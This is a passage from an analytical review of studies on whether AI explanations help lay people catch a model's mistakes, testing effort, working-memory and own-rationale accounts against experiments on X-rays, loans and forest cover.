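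Ratings and completion times reflect the effort people made, which may be less than the effort an explanation requires. Someone who ignores a difficult chart can finish quickly and report that the task was easy, just as someone given a clear explanation would. *The effects of explanations on automation bias* (Vered, Livni et al., 2023) used a game and a simulated radiology task, and found that explanations shortened completion times but did not reduce people's excessive reliance on the system, and sometimes increased it. The time people saved evidently did not come from better checking.

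People can also take longer on a task without rating it as more demanding. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 22 clinicians diagnose lung conditions with the help of a conversational AI. The clinicians took an average of 102 seconds per case when the AI made more mistakes and 88 seconds when it made fewer, but their NASA-TLX workload ratings did not differ significantly. The extra time fits the cost-benefit account, because checking is more useful when the AI is often wrong. But these clinicians had the training to notice the AI's mistakes, whereas a lay decision maker might miss them and so have no reason to slow down.

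In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, Ahn, Alikhani and colleagues (2025) asked lay people to rate six kinds of explanation in written scenarios, such as a bank refusing someone a loan. Explanations that contrasted the outcome with an alternative were not the most preferred or the most understandable overall, and preferences varied with cognitive load and the setting. Participants judged explanations given to people affected by a decision, but had no predictions to accept or reject, so their ratings can't show whether an easier explanation leads to better decisions.

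### Does less effort mean better decisions?

*Impact of Explainable AI on Cognitive Load* (Herm, 2023) compared effort, time and accuracy across five kinds of explanation. The study recruited 271 prospective physicians, mostly in their twenties, and analysed answers from 246. Each participant judged whether chest X-rays showed COVID-19, once without an explanation and once with each kind, and rated the mental effort from 1 to 7.

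| Explanation | Median effort | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 49% | 73 seconds |
| How the model works overall | 5 | 55% | 52 seconds |
| Counterfactual | 5 | 65% | 50 seconds |
| Similar cases | 4 | 68% | 60 seconds |
| Why not the other diagnosis | 3 | 81% | 39 seconds |
| Outline of the relevant area | 2 | 87% | 35 seconds |

The pattern seems to strongly support the effort conjecture. Accuracy rose and effort fell from explanations of the whole model to a simple outline of the part of the X-ray that influenced the model's prediction. When Herm grouped all the answers by effort rating, lower effort again went with higher accuracy.

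There are three reasons for caution. Every kind of explanation reduced effort compared with having none, so reading explanations did not add to the overall effort. Each participant saw only one X-ray with each kind of explanation, drawn from a pair that Herm had prepared for that kind, so some of the differences may be due to the images, although a physician reviewed whether the tasks were equally difficult. Effort and accuracy could also be correlated because an easy image produces both low effort and a correct answer.

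The times don't show whether people skipped the harder explanations. Participants took 60 seconds with similar cases, closer to the time without any explanation than to the 35 seconds with an outline. They may have studied the similar cases carefully, or ignored them and examined the X-ray as they would have without help.

Herm did not test whether participants could detect the model's mistakes, and suspected that the simplest explanations encouraged overreliance. The model was right on about 96 percent of the images in its validation set, so the gains in accuracy could have come simply from participants following it more often.

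Counterfactuals did better in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), a study in which 288 people accepted or rejected loan applications. One group had no AI. A second saw the AI's prediction, confidence and overall accuracy. Four more groups saw the same information plus one type of explanation: similar cases, feature contributions, a rule or counterfactuals. Participants practised on eight applications with feedback, then judged eight more without feedback. The AI was wrong on three of the final eight, which gave people a chance to catch its mistakes.

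Participants found counterfactual explanations harder to understand than feature contributions, but the counterfactual group still seemed to make more accurate decisions than people with no AI, and reported lower cognitive load when the AI was right. This suggests that participants did not simply ignore explanations they found hard to understand.

The gain in accuracy is tentative, however. Its p-value in the planned analysis was 0.015, which missed the threshold of 0.01 that Cau and Spano had set to allow for testing several hypotheses. Direct comparisons between the groups showed no significant differences, including between people who saw counterfactuals and people who saw only the AI's prediction.

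An exploratory analysis that separated the AI's right and wrong predictions gave a clearer result. Counterfactuals had an estimated effect of 0.87 on the log-odds of a correct answer, with an adjustment of −0.84 when the AI was right. If the first figure describes cases where the AI was wrong, as is usual in such a model, counterfactuals multiplied the odds of a correct answer in those cases by $e^{0.87}$, or about 2.4. Where the AI was right, the effect was $0.87 - 0.84 = 0.03$, which is close to zero. These estimates fit better with the reading that counterfactuals helped people reject mistakes and did little harm otherwise than with Cau and Spano's suggestion that they may sometimes confuse people when the AI is right.

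The study's similar cases looked almost identical to its counterfactuals, with three applications in a table and the differing values highlighted. They should have taken about as much effort to read, yet they had no measurable effect. The difference between the two groups was not significant, but it suggests that an explanation's content may matter as well as how hard it is to read.

Cau and Spano also asked people which information mattered most to their decisions. Explanations came second, behind the details of the application and ahead of the information about the AI. This is some evidence that people did not ignore the explanations, although they may not know or admit what they skipped. The overall ranking is also hard to reconcile with the results split by the AI's confidence, in which explanations came last for confident predictions and tied with the AI information for the rest.

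Need for cognition made no significant difference to accuracy or load among participants who saw explanations. This counts slightly against the effort conjecture, but participants earned a bonus for each correct decision, which may have led even those who dislike thinking hard to make an effort.

In the study by Chu and colleagues, load varied with the format of the explanation, but the accuracy of clinicians' decisions did not clearly change. The clinicians saw the AI's reasoning presented as a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. Decision trees received the lowest load ratings and flowcharts the highest, and clinicians also took the longest with flowcharts. Accuracy ranged from 95.5 percent with flowcharts to 97.3 percent with decision trees, a difference that was not statistically significant.

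The scores were so high that they had hardly any room to improve. Each format was used for 220 diagnoses, and the best format had only about four more correct answers than the worst. Every clinician saw an explanation in every condition, so the experiment compares formats but doesn't test whether having an explanation helped. These results don't rule out an effect of load on accuracy.

The clinicians' preferences did not follow load either. Most popular was highlighted text, which had the second-highest load ratings, and those who chose it said it was the most familiar format. People may like a familiar format even if it takes no less effort to read.

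### Load, knowledge and decisions in the same people

These experiments show that some explanations take more effort than others. It is much less clear that unfamiliar terms cause the extra effort for lay decision makers. To show this, a study would have to measure cognitive load, knowledge of the subject and the quality of decisions in the same people.

| Study | Load | Knowledge of the subject | Quality of decisions |
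|---|---|---|---|
| Vasconcelos and colleagues | Credits given up for an easier task | None needed | Overreliance, accuracy |
| Herm | Effort rating, time | Years of experience in medicine, as background | Accuracy |
| Cau and Spano | Difficulty rating | Familiarity rating | Accuracy, reliance |
| Chu and colleagues | NASA-TLX, time | All had clinical experience | Accuracy |

Only Cau and Spano measured all three and included knowledge in the analysis. Among people who saw explanations, those who were more familiar with loan approval did not differ significantly from the rest in accuracy or load. But the average familiarity rating was only 1.83 out of 5, where 1 meant no experience. Because nearly everyone was inexperienced, the study provides little evidence about the effect of knowledge.

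The loan task also lacked the unfamiliar terms that the effort conjecture depends on. Most people have never approved a loan, but they know what an income is, and participants generally found the application details easy to understand. The good results for counterfactuals may therefore show only that people will work through a demanding explanation when they know what its terms mean.

The conjecture's last step is that people who ignore an explanation make the same decision they would have made without it. This is nearly true by definition if only the explanation's content matters, but its presence could still affect people, for example by making the AI seem more trustworthy. Written directions did not have this effect in the maze experiments, since people who got them accepted no more wrong suggestions than people who got no explanation.

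A more direct test would keep the forest patches, the model and the chart layout the same and change only the words. One group would see "hillshade" and another "how brightly the sun lights the slope". If the plainer words made people spend longer on the chart and catch more of the model's mistakes, the effort of reading unfamiliar terms would be part of the problem. If people understood the chart and still couldn't tell which predictions were wrong, making it easier to read would not be enough.

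## The limits of working memory

People can lose track of what a chart contains even when they are willing to read it and know every word on it. According to the working-memory conjecture, people without domain expertise cannot keep enough in mind to combine the effects of several features with the case, the prediction and their own view. They may then fall back on the prediction, or on whichever bar they remember.

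### Counting what a reader has to hold

How much fits in working memory depends on what counts as one item. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) cites George Miller's 1956 argument that people can hold about seven items at once. An item can be a chunk, which is several pieces of information that a person treats as one. For example, the nine letters CIAFBINSA are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. This only works well for someone who has heard of the three agencies, so chunking depends on what the person already knows.

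Domain expertise probably works in a similar way. Suppose a contribution chart for the forest patch has five features: elevation, slope, distance to water, aspect and hillshade. A forester might recognise the five values as one familiar kind of site, while a lay reader sees five separate numbers. The forester can also group the bars that match expectations and remember separately only a bar that looks odd.

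| What the person holds | Lay reader | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Values of the features | 5 | 1 |
| Contributions | 5 | 1, plus 1 for each surprising bar |
| Model's prediction | 1 | 1 |
| Own first answer | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 12 | 4, or 5 with one surprising bar |

The table counts a contribution such as +0.30 as one item. If a lay reader stores its direction and size separately, the total rises to 17. By the table's count, the lay reader's total for $k$ features is $2k + 2$, which exceeds seven with three features. The expert's total need not grow with the number of features.

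This count is rough and probably too pessimistic about lay readers, because the chart stays on the screen. They can add up the bars one at a time, keeping only a running total in mind, and look back if they forget something. Judging whether the features make sense together does require holding several in mind at once, but a lay reader would struggle with that even with unlimited working memory.

If the conjecture is right, short explanations should also work better than long ones. A counterfactual that changes one feature contains about four items (the feature, its new value and the two predictions), far fewer than a chart with five bars. But many of the explanations that Wang and Yin tested failed on the forest cover task, and such a broad failure is somewhat hard to explain by limited working memory, which should not have affected the shorter ones.

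### Longer explanations and new concepts

Lage and colleagues tested how the size and structure of an explanation affect people who know nothing about its subject. They told participants that a machine-learning system had studied aliens and worked out which foods or medicines suited them. Each question concerned a different alien so that participants could not build up knowledge between questions. The explanation was a list of rules linking conditions, such as the weather and the alien's mood, to groups of foods or medicines.

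Participants answered questions about what the system would recommend, whether a given recommendation fitted the rules, and whether changing one condition would alter the answer. The researchers varied the number of rules from two to ten, the number of new concepts from one to five, and how often each condition appeared.

New concepts slowed people down most. Each one added about six seconds to the time people took to answer correctly, so going from one new concept to five added more than 20 seconds. Going from two rules to ten added only eight or nine seconds, and the effect of length was statistically significant in only one of the two domains. Repeating conditions made no significant difference.

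In this study, a concept was a combination of conditions that came up in several rules. Some explanations named and defined it at the top, while others spelled out the combination each time. People took about 8 seconds longer with named concepts in the food domain and 13 seconds longer in the medicine domain, even though a name might be expected to save memory by turning several conditions into one chunk. Lage and colleagues suggest that the definitions may have made the rules harder to scan, and wonder whether the result would change with familiar concepts.

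A designer could try to reduce the load on lay decision makers by combining elevation, aspect and hillshade into a single "cold-site score". This would imitate a forester's chunk, but a newcomer would first have to learn what the score meant.

None of these changes to the explanation had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people who found an explanation difficult took longer over it. When they hurried people in pilot studies, accuracy dropped sharply. So if the explanation stays in view, a limited working memory may mainly slow people down, and may lead to mistakes only when they can't or won't take the extra time. This brings the conjecture close to the effort account, since someone who remembers the chart poorly could make up for it by rereading.

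People were less accurate when they had to decide whether a change would alter the answer than when they only had to work out the recommendation. They probably had to go through the rules twice and compare the results, which fits the idea that holding intermediate results in memory is hard. Lage and colleagues also cite an experiment on house prices by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, in which longer explanations made people less accurate at predicting a model's output.

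Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people but analyzed only 367, mostly because the others failed the practice questions. The researchers say many of those who failed were rushing to get paid, but some may have failed because the explanations overloaded their working memory. The experiment also can't show that expertise reduces this load, because its tasks were about aliens, a subject in which no participant could have expertise.

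### Trading detail for lower load

Making an explanation shorter usually means leaving something out. In *COGAM*, Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020) tried to measure this trade-off using models of house prices. Their simplest explanation had one bar per feature, showing how strongly it affected the price. The most detailed had a line graph for each feature, showing how the price changed across the feature's whole range. Their compromise, also called COGAM, keeps curved graphs for the features that need them, uses bars for others and drops the least informative features.

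They measured load by counting "visual chunks". A line that rises, falls and rises again has three, because readers tend to break it up where it turns. To find out how much each kind of chunk costs, the researchers timed 305 people as they studied different displays, and estimated

$$\log t = 0.039\,N + 0.071\,L + 0.048\,B + \text{other terms}$$

where $t$ is reading time, $N$ is the number of sections in the curved graphs, $L$ is the number of straight-line graphs and $B$ is the number of bars. If the logarithm is the natural one, each extra bar lengthened reading by about 5 percent, and going from 4 bars to 12 lengthened it by nearly half ($e^{0.048 \times 8} \approx 1.47$).

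In the main study, 398 people each studied one of the three explanations, knowing that it would disappear. They then reproduced parts of it from memory. Afterwards, they saw the explanation again and used it to say how much the price would change if a feature changed.

People read COGAM faster than the full set of line graphs and remembered it better. It did about as well as the bars on both measures. But when participants could see the explanation again, the line graphs produced the most accurate answers, followed by COGAM and then the bars. Some participants complained that the bars required them to do the arithmetic themselves. Another said that "the charts were easy to understand when I was looking at them" but hard to remember afterwards.

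Someone deciding about a forest patch can usually see the explanation while deciding, so the answers people gave with the explanation in view seem more relevant than their drawings from memory. Those answers suggest that cutting detail to save memory can leave people understanding the model less well. The comparison is imperfect, though, because people had to apply these bars as multipliers to changes in a feature, whereas they only have to add up the bars in a contribution chart.

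The participants were also unusually good at reading charts, since only about one in five people who attempted the survey passed the screening test. Abdul and colleagues infer that most lay users would have trouble interpreting such explanations. They tested all participants' memory for digits and visual patterns, but did not report whether people with better memories understood more. That comparison would have been much closer to a direct test of the conjecture.

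### Rules, weights and forgetting

*Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) presents CoXAM, a cognitive model that simulates how a person uses an explanation to predict an AI's output. The explanation is either a decision tree, which gives rules such as "if alcohol is above 11, go right", or a list of weights, one for each feature.

The researchers first asked 24 students to think aloud while using both kinds of explanation. With rules, the students followed a path through the tree. With weights, some roughly multiplied each value by its weight and added up the results, while others just noted which values were high and whether each feature raised or lowered the prediction.

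CoXAM stores each weight, threshold or branch as a chunk in memory. The chunk's activation, which determines whether the simulated person can recall it, is

$$A_i = \ln\left(\sum_{j} \Delta t_{ij}^{-0.5}\right) - m_i + \varepsilon$$

where $\Delta t_{ij}$ is the time since the person's $j$-th use of chunk $i$, $m_i$ counts mismatches between the chunk and what the person is trying to recall, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. Recall succeeds if the activation is above a threshold. Suppose someone used a weight 4 seconds ago and 16 seconds ago, with no mismatches or noise. Its activation is $\ln(0.5 + 0.25) = -0.29$. A minute later it has fallen to −1.43, so with a threshold of −1 the person would have forgotten the weight. The simulated person chooses among ways of reasoning by weighing expected accuracy against the time each one takes.

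This equation describes forgetting, not how many things a person can hold in mind at once, so CoXAM covers only part of the working-memory conjecture. Still, its simulated accuracy closely matched that of 340 people who predicted how an AI would classify wines or mushrooms (r = 0.91 across conditions). Rawshan and colleagues labeled the classes "Type 1" and "Type 2" to reduce the influence of prior knowledge.

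People who used rules did much worse when they couldn't see them. Their accuracy on mushrooms was 78.7 percent with the rules in view and 63.9 percent without them; on wine, it was 74.8 percent and 63.9 percent. Hiding the weights made no significant difference. A general sense of the direction of each feature's effect is apparently easier to remember than a tree's thresholds. In CoXAM, too, poor memory did the least harm to simulated people who relied on this general sense. Contribution charts show the direction of each effect and normally stay in view, so forgetting should be less of a problem with them than with a tree that people have to remember.

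The study also varied the amount of information. Some participants saw weights for three features and others for six, while the trees had either two or three levels. By the rough count above, six features raise the lay reader's load from 8 items to 14. Yet complexity made no significant difference to accuracy.

One likely reason is that people don't try to hold every feature in memory. A student in the think-aloud study, for example, mainly looked at a mushroom's height and width. Ignoring features with small weights reduces the load on memory and does little harm if those features rarely change the answer. The result is evidence against a simple version of the conjecture, in which each added feature makes a lay reader more likely to fail. However, the study had only about 28 people for each combination of explanation, complexity and subject, so it could have missed a moderate effect. Participants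 also got feedback on 40 predictions, which gave them another way to learn what the AI did.

### People with more and less capacity

If limited working memory keeps lay decision makers from using explanations well, those with more of it should benefit more from them. Researchers can measure a person's working memory with tests that require remembering items while doing another task.

Working-memory capacity predicts how well people reason from unfamiliar numbers. *Why Combining Text and Visualization Could Improve Bayesian Reasoning* (2023) studied how people update a probability in light of evidence, using problems presented as text, charts or both. Each five-point increase on a working-memory test multiplied the odds of an exactly correct answer by 1.49, which would raise a 30 percent chance of being right to 39 percent, for example. The study did not include AI advice for people to accept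 or reject. Working memory is also closely related to general reasoning ability, so greater capacity may not have caused the better performance.

Research on automation comes closer to AI-assisted decisions. Rovira, Pak and McLaughlin (2016), in *Effects of individual differences in working memory on performance and trust*, studied systems that automated varying amounts of a task and sometimes gave wrong recommendations. Automating more of the task helped people when the system was right and harmed them when it was wrong. Both effects were stronger for people with lower working memory, who also tended to trust the automation more.

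This looks like the overreliance that worries designers of AI systems. People who can't hold enough of a problem in mind to check a recommendation may have little choice but to accept it. But Rovira and colleagues' results concern the recommendation itself, and don't show that an explanation would have overloaded anyone. An explanation that reduced the checking people had to do might even have helped those with low working memory capacity the most. Other automation experiments have had mixed results, and in some, working memory did not predict how people coped with a system's errors.

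In *Working memory and the need for explainable AI*, Liebherr, Gößwein and colleagues (2025) expected people with more working memory capacity to want explanations more, because they have capacity to spare for thinking about them. They tested the working memory of 215 adults by having them remember which boxes in a grid had contained which numbers. The participants then read about an AI that detects skin cancer, one that selects social media posts and one that sets car insurance prices. For each, they rated from 0 to 10 how important it was to understand how the AI decided.

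Working memory capacity was unrelated to these ratings, with correlations of 0.01 for skin cancer, −0.07 for social media and −0.01 for insurance. A study of 215 people has about an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.19, so a strong link is unlikely. The ratings did depend on the subject, averaging 7.3 for skin cancer and 7.6 for insurance, but only 6.2 for social media.

None of this tests whether working memory capacity affects decisions, because participants saw no explanation and had no prediction to accept or reject. Wanting an explanation is different from being able to use one. Two people might both rate the importance of understanding a skin-cancer diagnosis as 9 out of 10, though only one of them could follow a chart with five bars. Low capacity could also raise some people's ratings, because they find decisions hard and want more help, and lower other people's, because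 they want less to read.

Liebherr and colleagues suggest that their participants generally had enough working memory to understand AI explanations, though they acknowledge that people may behave differently with a real system than in hypothetical scenarios. Participants scored fairly high on the grid test, but they were given no explanation to read, so we can't tell how much working memory they would have needed to understand one.

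### An experiment that could test the conjecture

A limited search found no study that measures working-memory capacity, domain knowledge and the accuracy of AI-assisted decisions in the same people. Cau and Spano come close in their work on loan applications, but they measured need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys hard thinking, rather than working-memory capacity. *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) compares experts and non-experts who identify birds with the help of an AI that makes mistakes. The two groups differ in expertise, which could help people by letting them group information into chunks or by giving them their own reasons for a decision.

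To separate these possibilities, researchers could test the working memory of foresters and lay people, then have them all judge the same forest patches with the same model. Half of each group would see a five-feature contribution chart and half only the prediction. Let $G$ be the benefit of the chart to people with a given capacity and level of knowledge, measured by how much better they separate the model's right predictions from its wrong ones. A simple model is

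$$G = \beta_0 + \beta_C C + \beta_K K + \beta_{CK}\,C K$$

where $C$ is capacity relative to the average and $K$ is 0 for lay people and 1 for foresters. The working-memory conjecture predicts that $\beta_C$ is positive, because lay people with more room should gain more from the chart. It also predicts that $\beta_C + \beta_{CK}$ is close to zero, because foresters can chunk the features and need less room. If lay people mainly lack reasons to compare with the chart, $\beta_K$ should be positive and $\beta_C$ small.

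Working memory capacity correlates with other abilities, so a positive $\beta_C$ would not prove that memory is what limits lay people. The researchers could also randomly assign half of the participants to remember a six-digit number while they judge each patch, which would leave them less memory for the task. If memory is the limit, the chart should then help them less. Under the assumptions used earlier for Wang and Yin's forest task, detecting a 5.6-point benefit from an explanation takes about 112 people per group. Detecting a change of the same size in that benefit would take twice as many in each of four groups, or about 900 lay people.

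An easier approach would be to reduce what people have to remember and calculate. The screen could add up the bars as the person reads them and keep their first answer visible next to the model's prediction. Because this teaches people nothing about forests, any improvement in spotting the model's mistakes would have to come from the memory or effort it saves.

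## Judging a prediction against one's own reasons

Someone could understand and remember everything in a contribution chart and still not know whether to believe the prediction. The chart may show that elevation counted strongly towards spruce or fir, but judging whether it should have requires knowledge of trees. According to the own-rationale conjecture, explanations don't help lay decision makers because these people have no reasons of their own to compare with the model's.

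### The argument and its weak points

The argument is short:

1. An explanation exposes a mistake only if the reader can see that the model's reasons are bad.
2. Seeing that the reasons are bad takes knowledge of the subject.
3. Lay decision makers lack that knowledge.
4. So explanations do not expose the model's mistakes to lay decision makers.

Lay decision makers lack the relevant knowledge almost by definition, though people without training usually know something. For example, many people who have never studied forests know that conifers cope well with cold.

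Judging reasons also seems to take knowledge. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper about the explanations that language models give for their own answers, argues that people's ability to judge an explanation depends on their expertise. But even someone who knew nothing about trees would be suspicious if a chart showed that the forest model relied mainly on each patch's serial number. Elevation, slope and distance to water, however, all look like sensible things to consider, so a newcomer has little to object to.

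The most doubtful claim is that an explanation can expose a mistake only by showing bad reasons for the prediction. It might also do so by showing that the model has low confidence or was wrong on similar cases.

A person's own reasons can also be wrong. *Transparent AI* (2025) describes research by Han and colleagues in which lay people's trust depended on how accurately an explanation represented the model, while experts' trust depended on how well it matched what they already believed. This fits the conjecture, since the experts evidently compared the model's reasons with their own. But an expert with outdated beliefs would reject good predictions by making the same comparison.

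### What an implausible explanation is worth

An invented example shows how much knowledge matters. Suppose a model decides whether the main trees on a patch are spruce or fir, and is right on 80 of 100 patches. A forester finds the explanation implausible for 60 percent of the wrong predictions and 10 percent of the right ones. A lay reader finds it implausible for 30 percent of both, for reasons unrelated to forests. Both override the model whenever they find the explanation implausible.

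| Reader | Wrong predictions that seem implausible (of 20) | Right predictions that seem implausible (of 80) | Chance of error when the explanation seems implausible | Correct decisions after overriding (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forester | 12 | 8 | 60% | 84 |
| Lay reader | 6 | 24 | 20% | 62 |

The forester corrects 12 mistakes but overrides 8 correct predictions, which raises accuracy from 80 to 84 percent. When an explanation seems implausible to the lay reader, the chance that the prediction is wrong is still 20 percent. The lay reader corrects 6 mistakes but overrides 24 correct predictions, so accuracy falls to 62 percent, compared with 80 percent if the reader had accepted every prediction.

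In the symbols used earlier for the cost of checking, $q$ is the chance that a prediction is wrong, $d$ is the share of wrong predictions that a person rejects and $r$ is the share of right ones. Overriding improves accuracy only if

$$\frac{d}{r} > \frac{1-q}{q}$$

Overriding a model that is right 80 percent of the time improves accuracy only if the ratio exceeds 4. The forester's ratio is 6 and the lay reader's is 1. If the model were right 95 percent of the time, the ratio would have to exceed 19, so a person would have to know more to improve on it. Even the forester would lower accuracy from 95 to 88.5 percent by overriding it.

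The forester's figures of 60 and 10 percent depend on the explanations as well as on the forester. If explanations of wrong predictions sound as convincing as explanations of right ones, expertise helps people little. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) studied 85 healthcare practitioners who analysed chest X-rays with an AI's help. The usefulness of the explanations depended on how much correct information they contained and whether this matched the AI's own correctness. Written explanations led to significant overreliance even among these practitioners, though adding highlighted areas of the image reduced it.

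### A formal version

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, turned the conjecture into a theorem. They start with three functions of a case $X$:

- $f(X)$ is the true answer, $Y$.
- $g(X)$ is the model's prediction, $\hat{Y}$.
- $z(X)$, or $Z$, is 1 if the prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right.

A person has an approximate idea of each function, shaped by what Chen, Feng and colleagues call task-specific intuitions. These are beliefs about the subject, which may be right or wrong, such as that older people are less likely to reoffend. They do not include general abilities, such as telling the colours on a chart apart.

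The theorem assumes that explanations derive from the model alone. LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals fit this description, because each starts with the model's outputs. Chen, Feng and colleagues draw a diagram of which quantities depend on which, and standard rules for such diagrams then give

$$E \perp (Y, Z) \mid X, g$$

where $E$ is the explanation. In words, once we fix the case and the model, the explanation contains no further information about the true answer or about whether the model is wrong.

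This has different consequences for understanding the model and for catching its mistakes. If people can't see the prediction, an explanation can help them guess it, even if they know nothing about the subject. If they can see the prediction, an explanation can't bring them any closer to the truth, or help them recognise the model's errors, unless they have intuitions about the task. Without intuitions, the best policy is to follow the model. It follows that a person and a model cannot together outperform both the person alone and the model alone, a result known as complementary performance, unless the person brings some intuitions. (The proof leaves out tasks where people already know every answer, since they don't need help.)

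Chen, Feng and colleagues illustrate this with an alien who sorts texts by topic but understands no human language. If an explanation highlights the word "basketball", the alien can learn that the model associates this string of characters with sports, but it has no way to tell whether the text is about sports.

For people with intuitions about a task, an explanation can bring relevant knowledge to mind. They might notice that the model used a feature that shouldn't matter, or that a feature pushed the prediction in the wrong direction, as a forester might if high elevation counted against spruce. An explanation can also give people new ideas. In one data set of hotel reviews, the word "Chicago" helped a model identify fakes, partly because people who invent a review tend to leave out specific details such as the neighbourhood. Someone who works out why the word helps learns something about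 fake reviews. But a person with no intuitions can learn only what the model has learned, including its mistakes.

#### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem describes the best a perfectly rational reader could do. Such a reader could learn to understand the forest model without knowing anything about trees, so the theorem doesn't explain why many explanations in Wang and Yin's experiment failed to improve even participants' understanding of the model.

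The theorem also treats the prediction as a label alone and assumes that the model can provide nothing more informative. This leaves out confidence, which even the alien could work out by adding up the bars of a contribution chart. A probability of only 0.64 wouldn't justify overriding a prediction, since such predictions are still right more often than not, but it would help the alien decide which patches to send to a forester. The result therefore seems correct for yes-or-no decisions but too strong when applied to awareness of uncertainty.

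#### An experiment that removed people's intuitions

Chen, Feng and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 242 people each judged whether the people in eight profiles earned more than $50,000. Each profile had two features, education and age. A simulated AI made a prediction and highlighted the feature it had supposedly used. For 106 of the participants, the researchers replaced the features' names with "feature A" and "feature B" and their values with numbers such as 0.85, so that these participants could not use their intuitions about income.

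According to the paper's main text, people who saw the anonymous features agreed with the AI 70.64 percent of the time, compared with 54.32 percent for those who saw the real names, as the conjecture would predict. However, the appendix breaks down the anonymous group's agreement by type of profile, and those figures range from 39 to 49 percent, with an average of 45 percent. That average would mean that people without intuitions agreed with the AI less than the others. Until someone explains the discrepancy, this part of the experiment is weak evidence.

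Another comparison avoids this problem. It covers the 70 participants who saw named features and believed that income rises with education and age, but more with education. When the AI predicted a high income for a young person with a master's degree, or a low one for an older person who had only finished middle school, these participants agreed 90.71 percent of the time if it highlighted education and 83.57 percent if it highlighted age. The predictions were the same, so the 7-point difference is due to the explanation. People compare a model's explanation with their own reasons, at least when the explanation is this simple.

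The predictions themselves seem to have mattered much more. When the AI predicted the opposite of what these participants would expect, such as a low income for the young graduate, they agreed only 22 to 25 percent of the time. Chen, Feng and colleagues acknowledge that people might have rejected these predictions even if they had seen no explanation. The profiles were invented and had no true answers, so the experiment measured agreement rather than accuracy.

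### Explanations that contain facts about the world

Not every method that Wang and Yin tested draws its explanations from the model alone. A nearest-neighbour explanation can show the true label of each past case, which comes from outside the model. In the forest example, the label comes from a surveyor who inspected the trees.

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, compared explanations of this kind with LIME. Half of their 26 participants predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, this time from real census data, and half guessed which of five professions people had from short online biographies. Each participant judged 16 cases alone, then again with a model's predictions. Eight cases came with a LIME explanation, and the other eight with the two most similar cases from the model's training data,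 including the model's prediction and the true answer for each. The researchers deliberately included many of the model's mistakes, so it was right on only 10 of the 16 cases.

| | Income | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| Model alone, on these cases | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| With LIME | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| With similar cases and true answers | 71.1% | 71.2% |

LIME made participants more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Seeing similar cases also helped when the model was right, but did not clearly reduce their accuracy when it was wrong.

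Copying the true answer from the nearest case would have given participants 63 percent on income and 60 percent on professions, below the 71 percent they reached. They seem to have benefited mainly from seeing where the model had failed before. When the model had been wrong about both similar cases, most participants took this as a sign that its current prediction was unreliable.

The detailed results suggest that this sign was very informative. Participants saw similar cases alongside 78 wrong predictions and 130 right ones. The model had been wrong about both similar cases for 23 of the wrong predictions and none of the right ones. Participants gave the correct final answer for 20 of those 23 predictions. When the prediction was wrong but the model had been right about both similar cases, they were correct only 9 times out of 33.

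Even the alien could follow the rule "if the model was wrong about both similar cases, reject its prediction", because it takes no knowledge of incomes or professions to notice two mistakes. In the yes-or-no forest example, if a sign appeared for 29 percent of wrong predictions and no right ones, rejecting the predictions with that sign would raise accuracy from 80 to about 86 percent. That is more than the forester gained by judging the model's reasons. The true benefit would probably be smaller, because in a larger sample the model would sometimes be right despite two mistakes on similar cases.

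An explanation that includes facts from outside the model can expose a mistake even if the reader doesn't see that the model's reasons are bad. This is an exception to the own-rationale argument, but it doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only explanations made entirely from the model.

The study is a limited test of what lay decision makers can do. Chen, Liao and colleagues chose tasks that most people can reason about, and 42 percent of their participants considered themselves experts in machine learning or AI, so they may have been unusually quick to look for signs that a model was failing. The researchers describe their numerical results as exploratory. They also had no condition in which people saw only the predictions, and everyone worked alone first, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. But practice should have helped people equally with both kinds of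 explanation.

If similar cases can be this useful, nearest neighbours might have been expected to do better in Wang and Yin's experiments. The way they were chosen may partly explain why they didn't. Chen, Liao and colleagues took the two closest cases whatever their labels, and cite Wang and Yin as having looked specifically for examples with different true labels. If every explanation includes examples of both answers, decision makers can learn little about any one case from the mix of labels.

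### What people do when their own reasons are weak

Participants in the study by Chen, Liao and colleagues thought aloud as they used the explanations, which showed how they compared the model's reasons with their own. The researchers identified three kinds of intuition that participants used to reject a prediction.

An explanation hardly matters to someone who is sure of the answer itself, as some participants were. One knew that truck drivers who haul private goods earn quite a lot, and said "I'm actually going to ignore the AI prediction".

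Others criticised the explanation based on their own views about particular features. They might object that the model gave age too little weight, or that it used the word "university" but not "adjunct". Participants also combined features into new ones, for example by inferring someone's career stage from their age, education and occupation. The own-rationale conjecture describes this process.

The third kind of intuition was about AI rather than the subject matter. Participants, especially those with experience in machine learning, suspected that models might be biased or handle unusual cases badly. Some also noticed when a chart's bars pointed about equally in both directions. In principle, a decision maker could use these clues without domain expertise, but even in this technically trained group, only a few participants recognised them in LIME explanations.

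People without a strong view of the answer usually examined the explanation more closely. If they found nothing wrong with it, or couldn't make sense of it, they tended to accept the prediction. One participant studied a LIME chart for a long time, admitted to knowing little about the occupation, and concluded "I'm more comfortable relying on the AI prediction". This behavior fits the conjecture well and is hard to reconcile with the idea that people defer because they don't bother to read, though speaking aloud to a researcher may have made participants more diligent than usual.

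The most telling cases are those where participants had been right when working alone, then saw a wrong prediction with a LIME explanation. They gave the right answer again in only 13 of 31 such cases. In the other 18, they said one of the following:

- In eight cases, they admitted that their own view was weak.
- In six, they found the explanation agreeable.
- In four, they disagreed with the explanation and accepted the prediction anyway.

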